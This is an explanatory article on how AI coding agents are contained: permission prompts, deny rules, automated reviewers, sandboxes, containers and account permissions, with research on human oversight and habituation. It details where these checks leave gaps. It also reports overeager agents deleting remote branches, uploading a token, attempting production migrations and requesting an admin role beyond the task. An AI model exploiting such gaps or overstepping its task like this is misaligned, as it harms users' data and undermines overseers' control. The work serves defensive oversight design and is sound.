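# What overseers of AI agents believe about containment, and what actually enforces it

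## Agents, overseers and mental models

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. Containment is everything that limits what the agent can read, change, run or send. Some of these limits are technical barriers. Others depend on the overseer, who is the developer, operator or end user responsible for what the agent does. The overseer often has to approve the agent's actions one at a time, so how well containment works depends on both the software and what overseers believe about it.

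Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free up disk space on a laptop. The agent proposes a shell command that would delete several folders, and a prompt in the terminal lets the developer allow or refuse it. One of the folders is outside the project and holds family photos. The developer glances at the command, thinks the sandbox would catch any mistake, and clicks "allow". No sandbox is running, so the command deletes the photos.

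The language model generated that command, but a model can't delete anything by itself. It produces a *tool call*, a request for one action, which the program around the model, the *harness*, passes on to the computer. (Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses.) The harness can also refuse the request, log it, or require a person's approval. The box in the terminal was a *permission prompt*, which asks the overseer to allow or refuse one action before it runs. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. So the developer was counting on an *enforcement point*, a place where a forbidden action stops, whatever the agent or the user intends. There was no enforcement point, so only the developer's response to the prompt could stop the command from reaching the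 disk.

That belief about the sandbox was part of the developer's *mental model*, the working idea of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict it and decide what to do. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, a good mental model helps a user simulate the system in their head and know its limits. In his 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Donald Norman described people's actual mental models as incomplete and unstable, and noted that people confuse similar devices.

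People still act on these models. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, identified eight such models among home computer users, four about viruses and four about hackers, and showed how people used them to justify ignoring expert advice. Ur and Mondal (2018), in *Mental Models; User Education*, a set of lecture slides, give an example from Wash's 33 interviews in which anti-virus software seemed important to people who thought viruses supported crime, but less important to people who thought of viruses as buggy software. Skipping anti-virus software is sensible if a virus is just buggy software, in the same way that clicking "allow" without much thought is sensible if a sandbox would stop the damage.

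### Which safeguard exists, what it covers, who decides

The developer in the example was wrong about which safeguard exists. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. Even when the user turns it on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required software package is missing, unless the user has changed another setting. In Codex, by contrast, sandboxing is automatic in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* guide. Someone who learned on Codex and then switched to Claude Code could therefore carry over a belief that was correct for Codex, which is Norman's point about similar devices.

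A person can also know that a sandbox is running and be wrong about what it covers. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands. A developer might add a folder of passwords to the sandbox's list of unreadable paths and conclude that the agent can't read them, but the agent's built-in file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules, so the list doesn't block it. Even a sandbox that works perfectly doesn't prevent every mistake. By default, sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, so an agent can wreck a week of unsaved work there without leaving the sandbox. If the user had asked only for a summary of the project, that would be *overreach*, an action that goes beyond the task the user gave, whether or not the agent had permission for it.

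The remaining mistake is about who or what *decides*. Lecturers at the University of Texas, in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, include among common misunderstandings the idea that the model executes a tool directly; in fact nothing changes on disk until the harness runs it. But it's also easy to assume that the harness always asks a person. When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may try it again *outside*, and who approves the retry depends on the user's settings:

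- In manual mode the developer gets a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)".
- In auto mode a second model judges the command. This is an *automated reviewer*, which allows, blocks or escalates an agent's actions in place of a person.
- In *bypass mode*, a setting in which the agent acts without permission prompts, the retry normally just runs.
- If the developer once wrote a rule that allows the command, the rule approves the retry too, and no prompt appears.

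Anyone who clicks "allow" at the manual-mode prompt because they expect the sandbox to catch mistakes is removing the protection they are relying on.

Codex also has an automated reviewer. With the setting that OpenAI's *Auto-review* page describes, a separate agent, instead of a person, reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary. Unlike a sandbox, such a reviewer judges each action as it comes, and it can judge wrongly. Anthropic calls its own reviewer "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and that users couldn't always control those guardrails.

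### Overtrust and undertrust

*Overtrust* is relying on a safeguard more than its actual protection warrants, and *undertrust* is relying on it less. Identifying either one requires comparing how likely the overseer thinks the safeguard is to stop a particular action with how likely it actually is to do so. Each action needs a separate comparison because the same developer can overtrust a sandbox with respect to file tools and undertrust it with respect to shell commands.

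Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Three of the interviewees said they paid less attention to permission requests in a controlled environment. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request there. This might be overtrust, or it might be reasonable, since letting people relax is a large part of what a sandbox is for. It depends on whether each person's environment covers the actions they were approving, which interviews and questionnaires can't establish. Where it doesn't, a harmful action can go ahead, as in the example, because the person who could have refused it thought something else would block it.

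As an example of undertrust, Salerno and colleagues describe participants who won't let an agent use Git, the tool developers use to record and share versions of their code, on its own. GitHub's coding agent can push its changes to a dedicated branch but can't push directly to the default one. A developer who won't let it use Git for fear of damage to the default branch is undertrusting that restriction, although some developers may just want to write their own commits. Undertrust wastes time, and one interviewee complained about having to click something every ten seconds. It also wears down attention, which may be worse. OpenAI presents its sandbox as a way to reduce "approval fatigue", and a developer who distrusts the sandbox and keeps every prompt switched on may well start approving them without reading them.

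### When an approval step is oversight

There was a human in the loop when the photos disappeared. Whether that amounted to oversight is a separate matter, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to decide it. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk and ask what a person needs in order to achieve that. Their answer has four conditions:

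- *causal power*, the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*, sufficient knowledge of the situation;
- *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it;
- *fitting intentions*, which roughly means wanting to do the job properly.

The argument is conceptual, not experimental, and the authors treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. But the conditions apply fairly easily to permission prompts.

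The overseer needs the information to judge. For the deletion command, that means knowing which folders it would remove, what they contain, whether a backup exists, and what (if anything) would stop the command if it were wrong. An accurate mental model of containment is therefore part of epistemic access. The text of a command can leave out much of this information. For example, a prompt might show only "make clean", which runs whatever the project's build file contains for it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another.

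Sterz and colleagues list time pressure and exhaustion among the things that undermine oversight, but they also point out that it can be reasonable for overseers to turn to other work when a system nearly always gets things right. After a while without bad consequences, this inattention may become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". *Habituation*, in which people pay less attention to a signal that is repeated without consequence, has a similar effect.

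The overseer also needs the power to stop the action, so the prompt must come before the action and the harness must wait for the answer. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

A refusal also has to stop the agent from getting the same result another way. Suppose the developer had refused the deletion, but the agent had then written a short script that deleted the same folders, and an old rule had let the script run without a prompt. The photos would be gone even though the button had worked. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting a single action from rejecting an entire approach. Otherwise a refusal blocks only one command, even though the overseer objected to losing the folder.

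Developers may not meet the condition of fitting intentions, even though hardly any of them wants to lose files. Sterz and colleagues describe a role conflict in which the person who oversees a system also uses it to get work done. Their example is a manager who has to guard against unfair hiring while also inviting only the best candidates. A developer approving an agent's commands has a similar conflict, because they want the task finished and each refusal delays it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the same four conditions to interfaces, acknowledges that designers may not be able to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests.

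These conditions also matter for blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an overseer who lacks one isn't responsible for the outcome, even if their click is on record. People seem to feel something similar. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one.

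### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written a version of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. They must also be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, which the Act describes as the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

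The article covers information and the power to intervene well, but it neglects time, since nothing in it limits how many decisions one person has to make in an hour. It addresses attention only through the clause on automation bias, and people who are aware of a bias can still be subject to it. Sterz and colleagues found that clause out of place, since automation bias is only one of many psychological effects that weaken oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Deployers do have a duty of their own under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

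None of this binds anyone yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. For most systems already on the market by then, the duties begin only if the design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

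Many coding agents may never fall under Article 14, because writing software is not an Annex III use. But DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes non-binding draft guidelines from May 2026, under which a tool that its provider presents as broadly applicable can count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft as saying that human involvement has no effect on the classification, so keeping a permission prompt would not stop a tool from counting as high-risk.

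### Approval rate and catch rate

Two quantities are easy to confuse when measuring whether an approval step works. The *approval rate* is the share of all requests that the overseer allows. The *catch rate* is the share of dangerous or unauthorised requests that the overseer refuses. Salerno and colleagues cite an approval rate of 93% in Claude Code. That figure doesn't show whether overseers are rubber-stamping requests, though they may be.

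Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. An overseer with an approval rate of 93% refuses 70 of them. Those 70 might include all ten dangerous requests or none:

| Overseer | Approval rate | Dangerous requests refused | Catch rate | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses 70, including every dangerous one | 93% | 10 of 10 | 100% | 60 of 990 |
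| Refuses 70, all of them harmless | 93% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 70 of 990 |
| Allows everything | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 of 990 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 10 of 10 | 100% | 990 of 990 |

In general, if *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the overseer refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − [*d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*].

When *d* is 1%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% changes the approval rate by only one percentage point. Nearly all the rest of the approval rate depends on *f*, which reflects how the overseer treats requests that were fine. An approval rate of exactly 100% is an exception, because it implies a catch rate of zero if there was anything to catch. A catch rate can also mislead, as the last row of the table shows. An overseer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, but the agent does no work,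 so the catch rate should be reported with *f*.

A catch rate is hard to measure in practice because somebody has to know which requests were dangerous. A log of ordinary use records the clicks, but usually nobody has labelled the requests. A researcher who plants ten bad requests in an experiment has the labels, but the participants know they are in a study and are probably using a machine that doesn't hold their family photos.

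## Where containment is enforced

A catch rate describes only the person at the prompt. Other safeguards stand between an agent and the computer, and they differ in who or what decides: the model, a pattern in a settings file, a second model, the operating system, or someone else's server. UT Austin's teaching slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, reduce every permission system to two questions: what the agent can touch and when it must ask. Limits on what the agent can touch are generally firmer, because they keep working when the model is wrong and nobody is watching.

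Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in an online shop's order system. The project's instruction file includes a rule against touching production, the live system that customers use. The developer also wrote a deny rule against one delete command and turned on a sandbox that limits where commands can write files. The sandbox leaves the network open, which is fairly normal. UT Austin's course settings for Codex do the same because software installs fail otherwise. The agent can read the production database password, which is stored in a file in the project folder.

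This agent could try to delete a folder on the laptop, delete the orders table in the production database, or send customer records to an outside address. Which of these actions would be blocked?

### Written instructions

"Don't touch production" is only part of the text in the model's context, and nothing forces the model to comply. Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, the project instruction file for Claude Code, shape what the model tries to do, but according to Anthropic they don't change what the harness allows. The wording is also ambiguous. If the agent queries the production database to find out why the test fails, the developer would probably say it has touched production, but the model may treat reading as harmless.

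Claude Code's auto mode partly enforces such instructions, because its automated reviewer reads the user's messages and CLAUDE.md. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks even pushes that the default rules would allow, until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met.

But Claude Code doesn't store the restriction as a rule. The reviewer has to find it in the transcript at every check, and in a long session the harness may shorten the transcript to save space (*compaction*). Anthropic warns that if compaction removes the message that set a boundary, such as "don't push", the boundary can be lost, though the developer may still be relying on it.

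### Trained restraint

Model developers also train their models to avoid harmful actions, and most models would refuse a plain request to wipe an operating system. The software consultancy Scott Logic calls this the first line of defence but leaves it out of its list of main approaches, arguing that the behaviour is neither deterministic nor documented and that some input or situation could always defeat it. The consultancy also warns that most people use a model hosted by another company, and someone who broke into that company's systems could add tool calls to the model's replies. An unprotected harness would run those calls however well the model had been trained.

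A more ordinary weakness is that a model can do damage while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post, gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- it is overeager, and takes a step the user wouldn't have approved in order to finish the task;
- it makes an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test one;
- it follows a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file or web page;
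- it is misaligned, and pursues a goal of its own.

The company's internal log of overeager behaviour includes an agent that deleted remote Git branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. An agent's aversion to harm offers little protection in such cases, because the action looks to the agent like the next step of the job.

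### The approval prompt

A permission prompt lets a person, instead of the model, decide whether a call runs, and a refusal stops that call. This safeguard depends more than any other on the person's attention. It also depends on the prompt appearing, which happens less often than many people might expect.

In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Most new sessions no longer start in that mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic says auto mode is the built-in default in current versions for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, although users and administrators can choose another mode. Even in manual mode, the agent can read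 files in the project folder without approval, so in the order-system example no prompt would appear when it opened the file with the production password.

In Codex's standard setting, by contrast, the agent edits files and runs commands inside the workspace without a prompt, and the harness prompts the user before the agent goes beyond the workspace or uses the internet. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends starting with this setting for most tasks.

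*Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has retired Codex's stricter "untrusted" policy, under which Codex asked before every change, even if the sandbox would have allowed it. Anyone who used that policy as a checkpoint now has to write rules to recreate the checkpoint.

One hurried click on a permission prompt can also approve hundreds of later requests that the overseer never sees. Claude Code's prompt for a shell command may include an option such as "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. Choosing it saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. Codex also saves a rule when the user adds a command to the allow list, and it may suggest how broad the rule should be. OpenAI tells users to review that suggestion carefully.

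If the overseer of a Claude Code session picks "No" and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and continues working, whereas a "No" without a comment in the main conversation stops the turn. This partly meets the request by Salerno and colleagues for a way to reject a whole approach instead of one action, provided that the overseer knows that the two refusals have different effects.

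UT Austin's slides list the belief that more frequent prompts make the user safer as a common misunderstanding. They call a prompt that someone clicks without reading "configuration debt", meaning the user should fix the rule that produced it. This seems right for harmless prompts. But for the production database, the prompt might be the only safeguard left, and it would work only if the developer noticed that the address in the command belonged to the live system.

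### Allow, ask and deny rules

A permission rule is a pattern in a settings file that the harness compares with each tool call. In Claude Code, allow rules skip the approval prompt, ask rules force one, and deny rules block the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later match is more specific. If a developer denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service and then allows one harmless listing command, the listing command stays blocked.

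Deny rules take effect whether or not anyone is paying attention. They apply even in bypass mode, and a deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other. A team can therefore put its prohibitions in a shared file, and an organisation can enforce them through *managed settings*, which individual users can't override. However, on a machine with neither managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, an installed mod (an add-on that can make permission decisions) can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

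A rule that denies a whole tool stops the agent from using it at all, but a rule that denies a particular shell command only compares text. Programs can delete files under many names and in many ways, so a rule against one deletion command can miss others. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form of the command the agent usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Rules against reading a file similarly apply to the built-in file tools and to the file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not to every program that might open the file.

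Elsewhere in its documentation, Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants "a hard guarantee" that a boundary stated in conversation will last. The two statements are compatible only because the guarantee is limited to calls that match the rule. The rule won't disappear from the transcript, but it may not stop a different call with the same effect.

In the example, the deny rule would block only the delete command it names. It would not block a different command that removed the same folder, or deletions in the database, which are requests in the database's own language rather than file commands.

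In the UT Austin slides, the instructor shows the class a personal settings file that allows every shell command except about twenty disastrous ones. The instructor describes the denied commands as guardrails against accidents and warns students not to start with the same settings. The instructor can tolerate this arrangement because everything important is already committed and pushed to a remote repository, and because the instructor reviews the changes afterwards. A student who copied the file without those habits could lose work to a destructive command that the list doesn't cover.

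### The automated reviewer

An automated reviewer can judge an action that no rule describes. Anthropic's version, which it calls a classifier, works as follows in auto mode, according to the engineering post and the current documentation:

1. The harness applies the user's rules. Before that, on entering auto mode, it sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit almost any code, since they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
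2. Actions that only read, and file edits inside the project folder, mostly go ahead without review. Edits to protected files, such as the agent's own settings, are an exception.
3. The harness sends most of what remains to the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests and file changes outside the project.
4. The classifier makes a quick decision, a single word for block or allow, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "allow", the action runs.
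5. If the answer is "block", the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it step by step. This pass clears many harmless actions that the quick one flagged.
6. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

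Users can't change those thresholds. Claude Code originally ended the run at the threshold if the agent was running from a script, so that no person was available. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

The classifier receives only the user's messages, the project instructions and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because an attacker's text would enter through them. A separate check scans the tool results for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning for the agent when it finds any.

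Because of this design, if the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up.

Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user has authorised. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't specify which branch the agent may overwrite.

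In auto mode, the classifier is designed to always block some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user approves them. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The defaults look fairly good for the order-system example. They block production migrations, irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and sending sensitive data to outside addresses. The instruction "Don't touch production" adds a further reason to block. But the defaults allow the agent to read a project's secrets file and send each credential to the service it belongs to, because ordinary development requires that. Logging in to the production database may therefore look normal, so protection may depend on the classifier recognising the deletion. The classifier is a model making a judgement, and in Anthropic's own tests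 it let some dangerous actions through.

The return to manual approval also has all the weaknesses of an ordinary prompt, and probably a few more. It sensibly brings back a person when the agent has been pushing against limits, but that person may have been doing something else for two hours and now has to judge an action without having followed the work that led to it.

Codex's reviewer checks less, since routine actions inside the sandbox never reach it. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, which give it more context but also expose it to more misleading text. Codex aborts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn.

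In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent continued by a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The figures vary with the task and the settings, but the sandbox's boundary determines which actions are reviewed. If the network is open, as in the example, a database deletion could be among the thousands of actions that no person or system reviews.

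### The operating-system sandbox

The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to each command while it runs, and to any processes the command starts. This solves the problem with text matching, because a rule can only match the words "make clean", whereas the sandbox limits what the commands in the build file can delete.

A sandbox works without anyone's attention once it is running, so its protection depends on its defaults and coverage. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and it doesn't cover the built-in file tools, hooks (scripts that the user attaches to the agent's actions) or local *MCP servers* (programs that give an agent extra tools). If the developer in the example had connected a database tool through a local MCP server, the sandbox wouldn't have restricted it. On native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox.

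The limits on reading are much looser than those on writing. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user lists the files to protect. Scott Logic found these defaults surprising and noted that sandboxed commands also receive the user's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords.

Network limits make up for some of that. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an earlier edition of its guide, argues that file limits and network limits are both necessary. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the secrets it can read, and without file limits, it could alter the system to gain network access. Claude Code's list of permitted internet addresses starts empty, and commands reach the network only through a *proxy*, a program that checks each destination against the list. Most database drivers,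 the components that programs use to connect to a database, don't work through this proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even if the address is on the list.

In the example, that would make a direct deletion of the orders table fail inside Claude Code's sandbox, whatever the developer intended by leaving the network open. The agent might then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, and the decision would go back to a prompt, a rule or the automated reviewer. In Codex, the network is off by default, but if the developer turns it on without adding a policy for destinations, commands can connect anywhere, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A note reading "sandbox on, network on" would therefore mean quite different levels of protection in the two tools.

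When the sandbox is on, Claude Code by default runs sandboxed commands without asking, even if the user has written a general rule to ask before every shell command. The sandbox's boundary is meant to replace the prompt. A narrower ask rule, such as one for pushing to a remote repository, still produces a prompt. In auto mode, whether the reviewer also checks a sandboxed command depends on the set-up. In bypass mode, the built-in sandbox lets commands reach addresses that aren't on the list, unless the user or an administrator has made the list strict.

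Codex recommends letting the agent write to the workspace in folders under version control. It recommends read-only access in other folders, presumably because they have no history that could be used to undo a mistake. It also keeps the project's Git history folder read-only, so if the agent deleted half the project, the developer would lose only uncommitted work.

Codex's newer permission profiles, which are still in beta, let users make chosen files unreadable. But according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, if any configuration file that Codex loads contains an older sandbox setting, Codex normally uses the old settings and ignores the profile. A developer could write a profile to hide the production password and still leave it readable because of a forgotten line in another configuration file.

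Like Claude Code, a third coding agent, CodeBuddy Code, has users turn the sandbox on with a command, according to its documentation. WorkBuddy, which publishes the documentation, cautions that the sandbox may not be enabled even on a supported platform, because isolation also depends on the settings and on whether the required software is present. Anyone switching between these agents would do well to check whether the sandbox is on.

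### Containers, virtual machines and network limits

Many of the problems with Claude Code's sandbox come from what runs outside it. Putting the whole harness inside a boundary applies the same limits to file tools, hooks and MCP servers as to shell commands. One such boundary is a *container*, which has its own file system but shares the core of the host's operating system. Another is a *virtual machine*, which runs its own operating system core. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available, and tells users always to run bypass mode inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary around the whole process.

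The container's boundary protects what is outside it. The agent needs the project to do any work, so developers usually mount the project folder in the container with write access. The agent can still ruin that folder and use any credentials the developer has brought inside. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

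The network policy is at least as important as the container. Anthropic's example container includes a firewall that blocks every destination not on a list, and OpenAI's has a comparable one. If the production database isn't on the list, the agent can't reach it from the container, even if it has the password. Leaks are harder to rule out because the agent needs to contact some services, such as the company that runs the model or a code-hosting site, and data can leave through a permitted destination. Anthropic says that any set-up with outgoing network access can still leak what the agent can read.

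Someone also has to make sure that people use the container. A team can store the container's definition in the repository, but Claude Code doesn't require developers to use the container, so they can start the agent directly on their laptops. Anthropic calls this a convention, not an enforcement boundary, and leaves enforcement to the organisation's device management.

OpenAI enforces limits on its own staff's use of Codex with the sandbox, not a container. Its account of internal practice describes a central file that permits only the two sandboxed modes. It also describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and triggers a prompt for unfamiliar ones.

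### Accounts and credentials at the outside service

The production database, which isn't on the laptop, enforces its own permissions. For each request, it checks what the account making the request may do. If the account can read orders but not delete them, a deletion fails whether it came from the agent, a script the agent wrote, or the developer by mistake. The harness and its settings don't affect this check. Code-hosting services can also enforce their own rules. Claude Code's reviewer allows pushes to a repository's default branch unless another rule applies, but the service's branch protection can still refuse them.

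A service's own access controls are the firmest safeguard for anything stored on a server. They work without anyone paying attention when the agent acts, but they depend on someone having already created an account with narrow permissions. Scott Logic points out that agents usually run with their user's access. To be useful, they need to work with code repositories, issue trackers and other services, often with permission to change things. Even in a perfect container, an agent may have most of the powers that the developer had on the laptop. Scott Logic suggests that agents might eventually get their own identities, which would let a service treat the agent and the person differently.

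One of Anthropic's examples shows how the layers differ. Someone at the company asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The automated reviewer blocked this because the role didn't match the request, but that depended on the reviewer's judgement. If the agent's account had lacked permission to assign administrative roles, the cloud service would have refused, with no judgement needed.

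The other option is to keep the credential away from the agent. Codex's cloud version provides secrets while a set-up script installs software, then removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and give the agent a more limited credential. On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can *mask* a secret: sandboxed commands get a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved addresses. Masking hides the secret, but the agent can still do whatever the secret's account permits at those addresses.

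### The order-system example, safeguard by safeguard

The table shows what each safeguard contributes when it is the only one in operation. The row for file limits describes the sandbox the developer in the example set up, and the next row shows what network limits would add.

| Safeguard | Deletes a folder on the laptop | Deletes the production orders table | Sends customer records out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
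| Instruction: "don't touch production" | No, it doesn't mention local files | Only if the model complies | Only if the model counts reading as touching |
| Trained restraint | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Approval prompt | If it appears and the overseer refuses | If it appears and the overseer refuses | If it appears and the overseer refuses |
| Deny rule for one delete command | Only that command | No | No |
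| Automated reviewer | Usually blocks it, but can misjudge | Usually blocks it, but can misjudge | Usually blocks it, but can misjudge |
| Sandbox with file limits | Yes, for shell commands and folders outside the project | No | No |
| Sandbox with network limits added | Same as above | Yes, for sandboxed commands, if the database is off the list | Yes, for sandboxed commands, except through permitted addresses |
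| Container or virtual machine with network limits | Yes, for folders that the developer hasn't connected to it | Yes, if the database is off the list | Yes, except through permitted addresses |
| Account permissions at the database | No | Yes, if the account can't delete | Only if the account can't read the records |

The developer's two technical limits, the deny rule and the file sandbox, apply only to the laptop. Production matters far more, but the only limit there is a sentence in an instruction file. The mistake is easy to make because the set-up includes a rule, a sandbox and an explicit mention of production, and it takes some effort to notice that the rule and the sandbox don't cover production.

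The developer could easily repair this by replacing the production password with one for a test database that holds invented orders. The agent could still fix the failing test, but it would have no credential for deleting the real orders or reading the real customers' records. A read-only production account would be a weaker repair because, although it would protect the orders table, the agent could still copy every customer's details. The developer would therefore need network limits as well.

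## What earlier research on security warnings and permissions found

The developer in the order-system example had two working limits and expected them to cover something they didn't. People made this kind of mistake long before AI agents existed. Phones listed the permissions an app requested, browsers showed warnings about dangerous sites, and Windows required approval before a program could change the system. Researchers measured how people responded, and much of what designers now expect from permission prompts, including approval fatigue, comes from those studies.

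### What Android users noticed and understood

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and users could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, examined whether the list helped users. In the model they used, a person has to notice a warning, understand it, believe it and care about it before acting on it, so a failure at one step makes the later ones irrelevant.

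The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and met 25 others in a coffee shop, who installed apps on their own phones. The interviewers introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't reveal until the end that they studied security, because people tend to act more carefully when they know they are talking to security researchers.

Few people looked at the list of permissions. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions during their last installation. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 participants did (the researchers left out one person who had never installed an app without help). Ten others didn't look but knew that the list existed, and the remaining ten didn't know.

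Understanding was worse, with only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answering all three multiple-choice questions about permissions. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct choice and no wrong ones, and about half the answers included at least one correct choice. But when the coffee-shop participants explained the permissions of an app they already used, they got only 39% right on average.

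Felt and colleagues also asked whether that app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Of the 21 people whose apps couldn't send texts, 11 thought they could, often because the app had internet access or a permission under the heading "Phone calls". One of the 11 had some experience as an Android developer. To work out that an app can't send texts, a person has to know that Android has a separate permission for it and notice that the list doesn't include it. Working out what an agent can't do is hard for the same reason, since it depends on tools and settings that don't appear on the screen.

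The results on refusals help show how far to trust people's reports of their own oversight. In the survey, 56.7% said they had at least once decided not to install an app because of its permissions. In the coffee shop, researchers asked people who said "yes" which app it was and what they had objected to. Five of the 25 participants (20%) could give details, and two more said they had probably refused an app. The samples differ and 25 people is not many, but the survey figure may be too high because the "yes" options came first in the list and the question followed a quiz about permissions.

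Self-reports about attention were more accurate. They closely matched the observations, perhaps because the survey asked about one recent installation and "permissions" was only one of several possible answers. It is much easier to give a flattering answer to "Have you ever refused?"

Actually turning down an app doesn't show that someone understands permissions. Two of the five people who had turned down apps did very badly at explaining permissions, and one of them couldn't describe a single permission correctly. Only two of the 25 participants paid attention to permissions, understood them fairly well and had acted on them.

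### Why repetition wears attention down

Ten people knew about Android's permission list but ignored it, and three of them said they used to read it. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings at the time, and one participant had stopped worrying about location requests because so many apps made them.

This looks like habituation, which is partly perceptual. When a stimulus repeats, the brain's response to it weakens (*repetition suppression*). On one common account, the brain keeps a model of what it has already seen and does little further processing when the next stimulus matches. People therefore look less closely at the tenth warning than at the first, and may be responding largely to a memory of the earlier ones. Because this starts before any deliberate decision, it affects even people who fully intend to be careful. A Fox School of Business (2017) summary of a talk on this research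 points out that habituation is also useful most of the time, since the brain has no reason to devote maximum resources to everything.

Habituation differs from habit, a learned routine such as pressing Enter whenever a box appears. A person at a permission prompt can easily have both problems.

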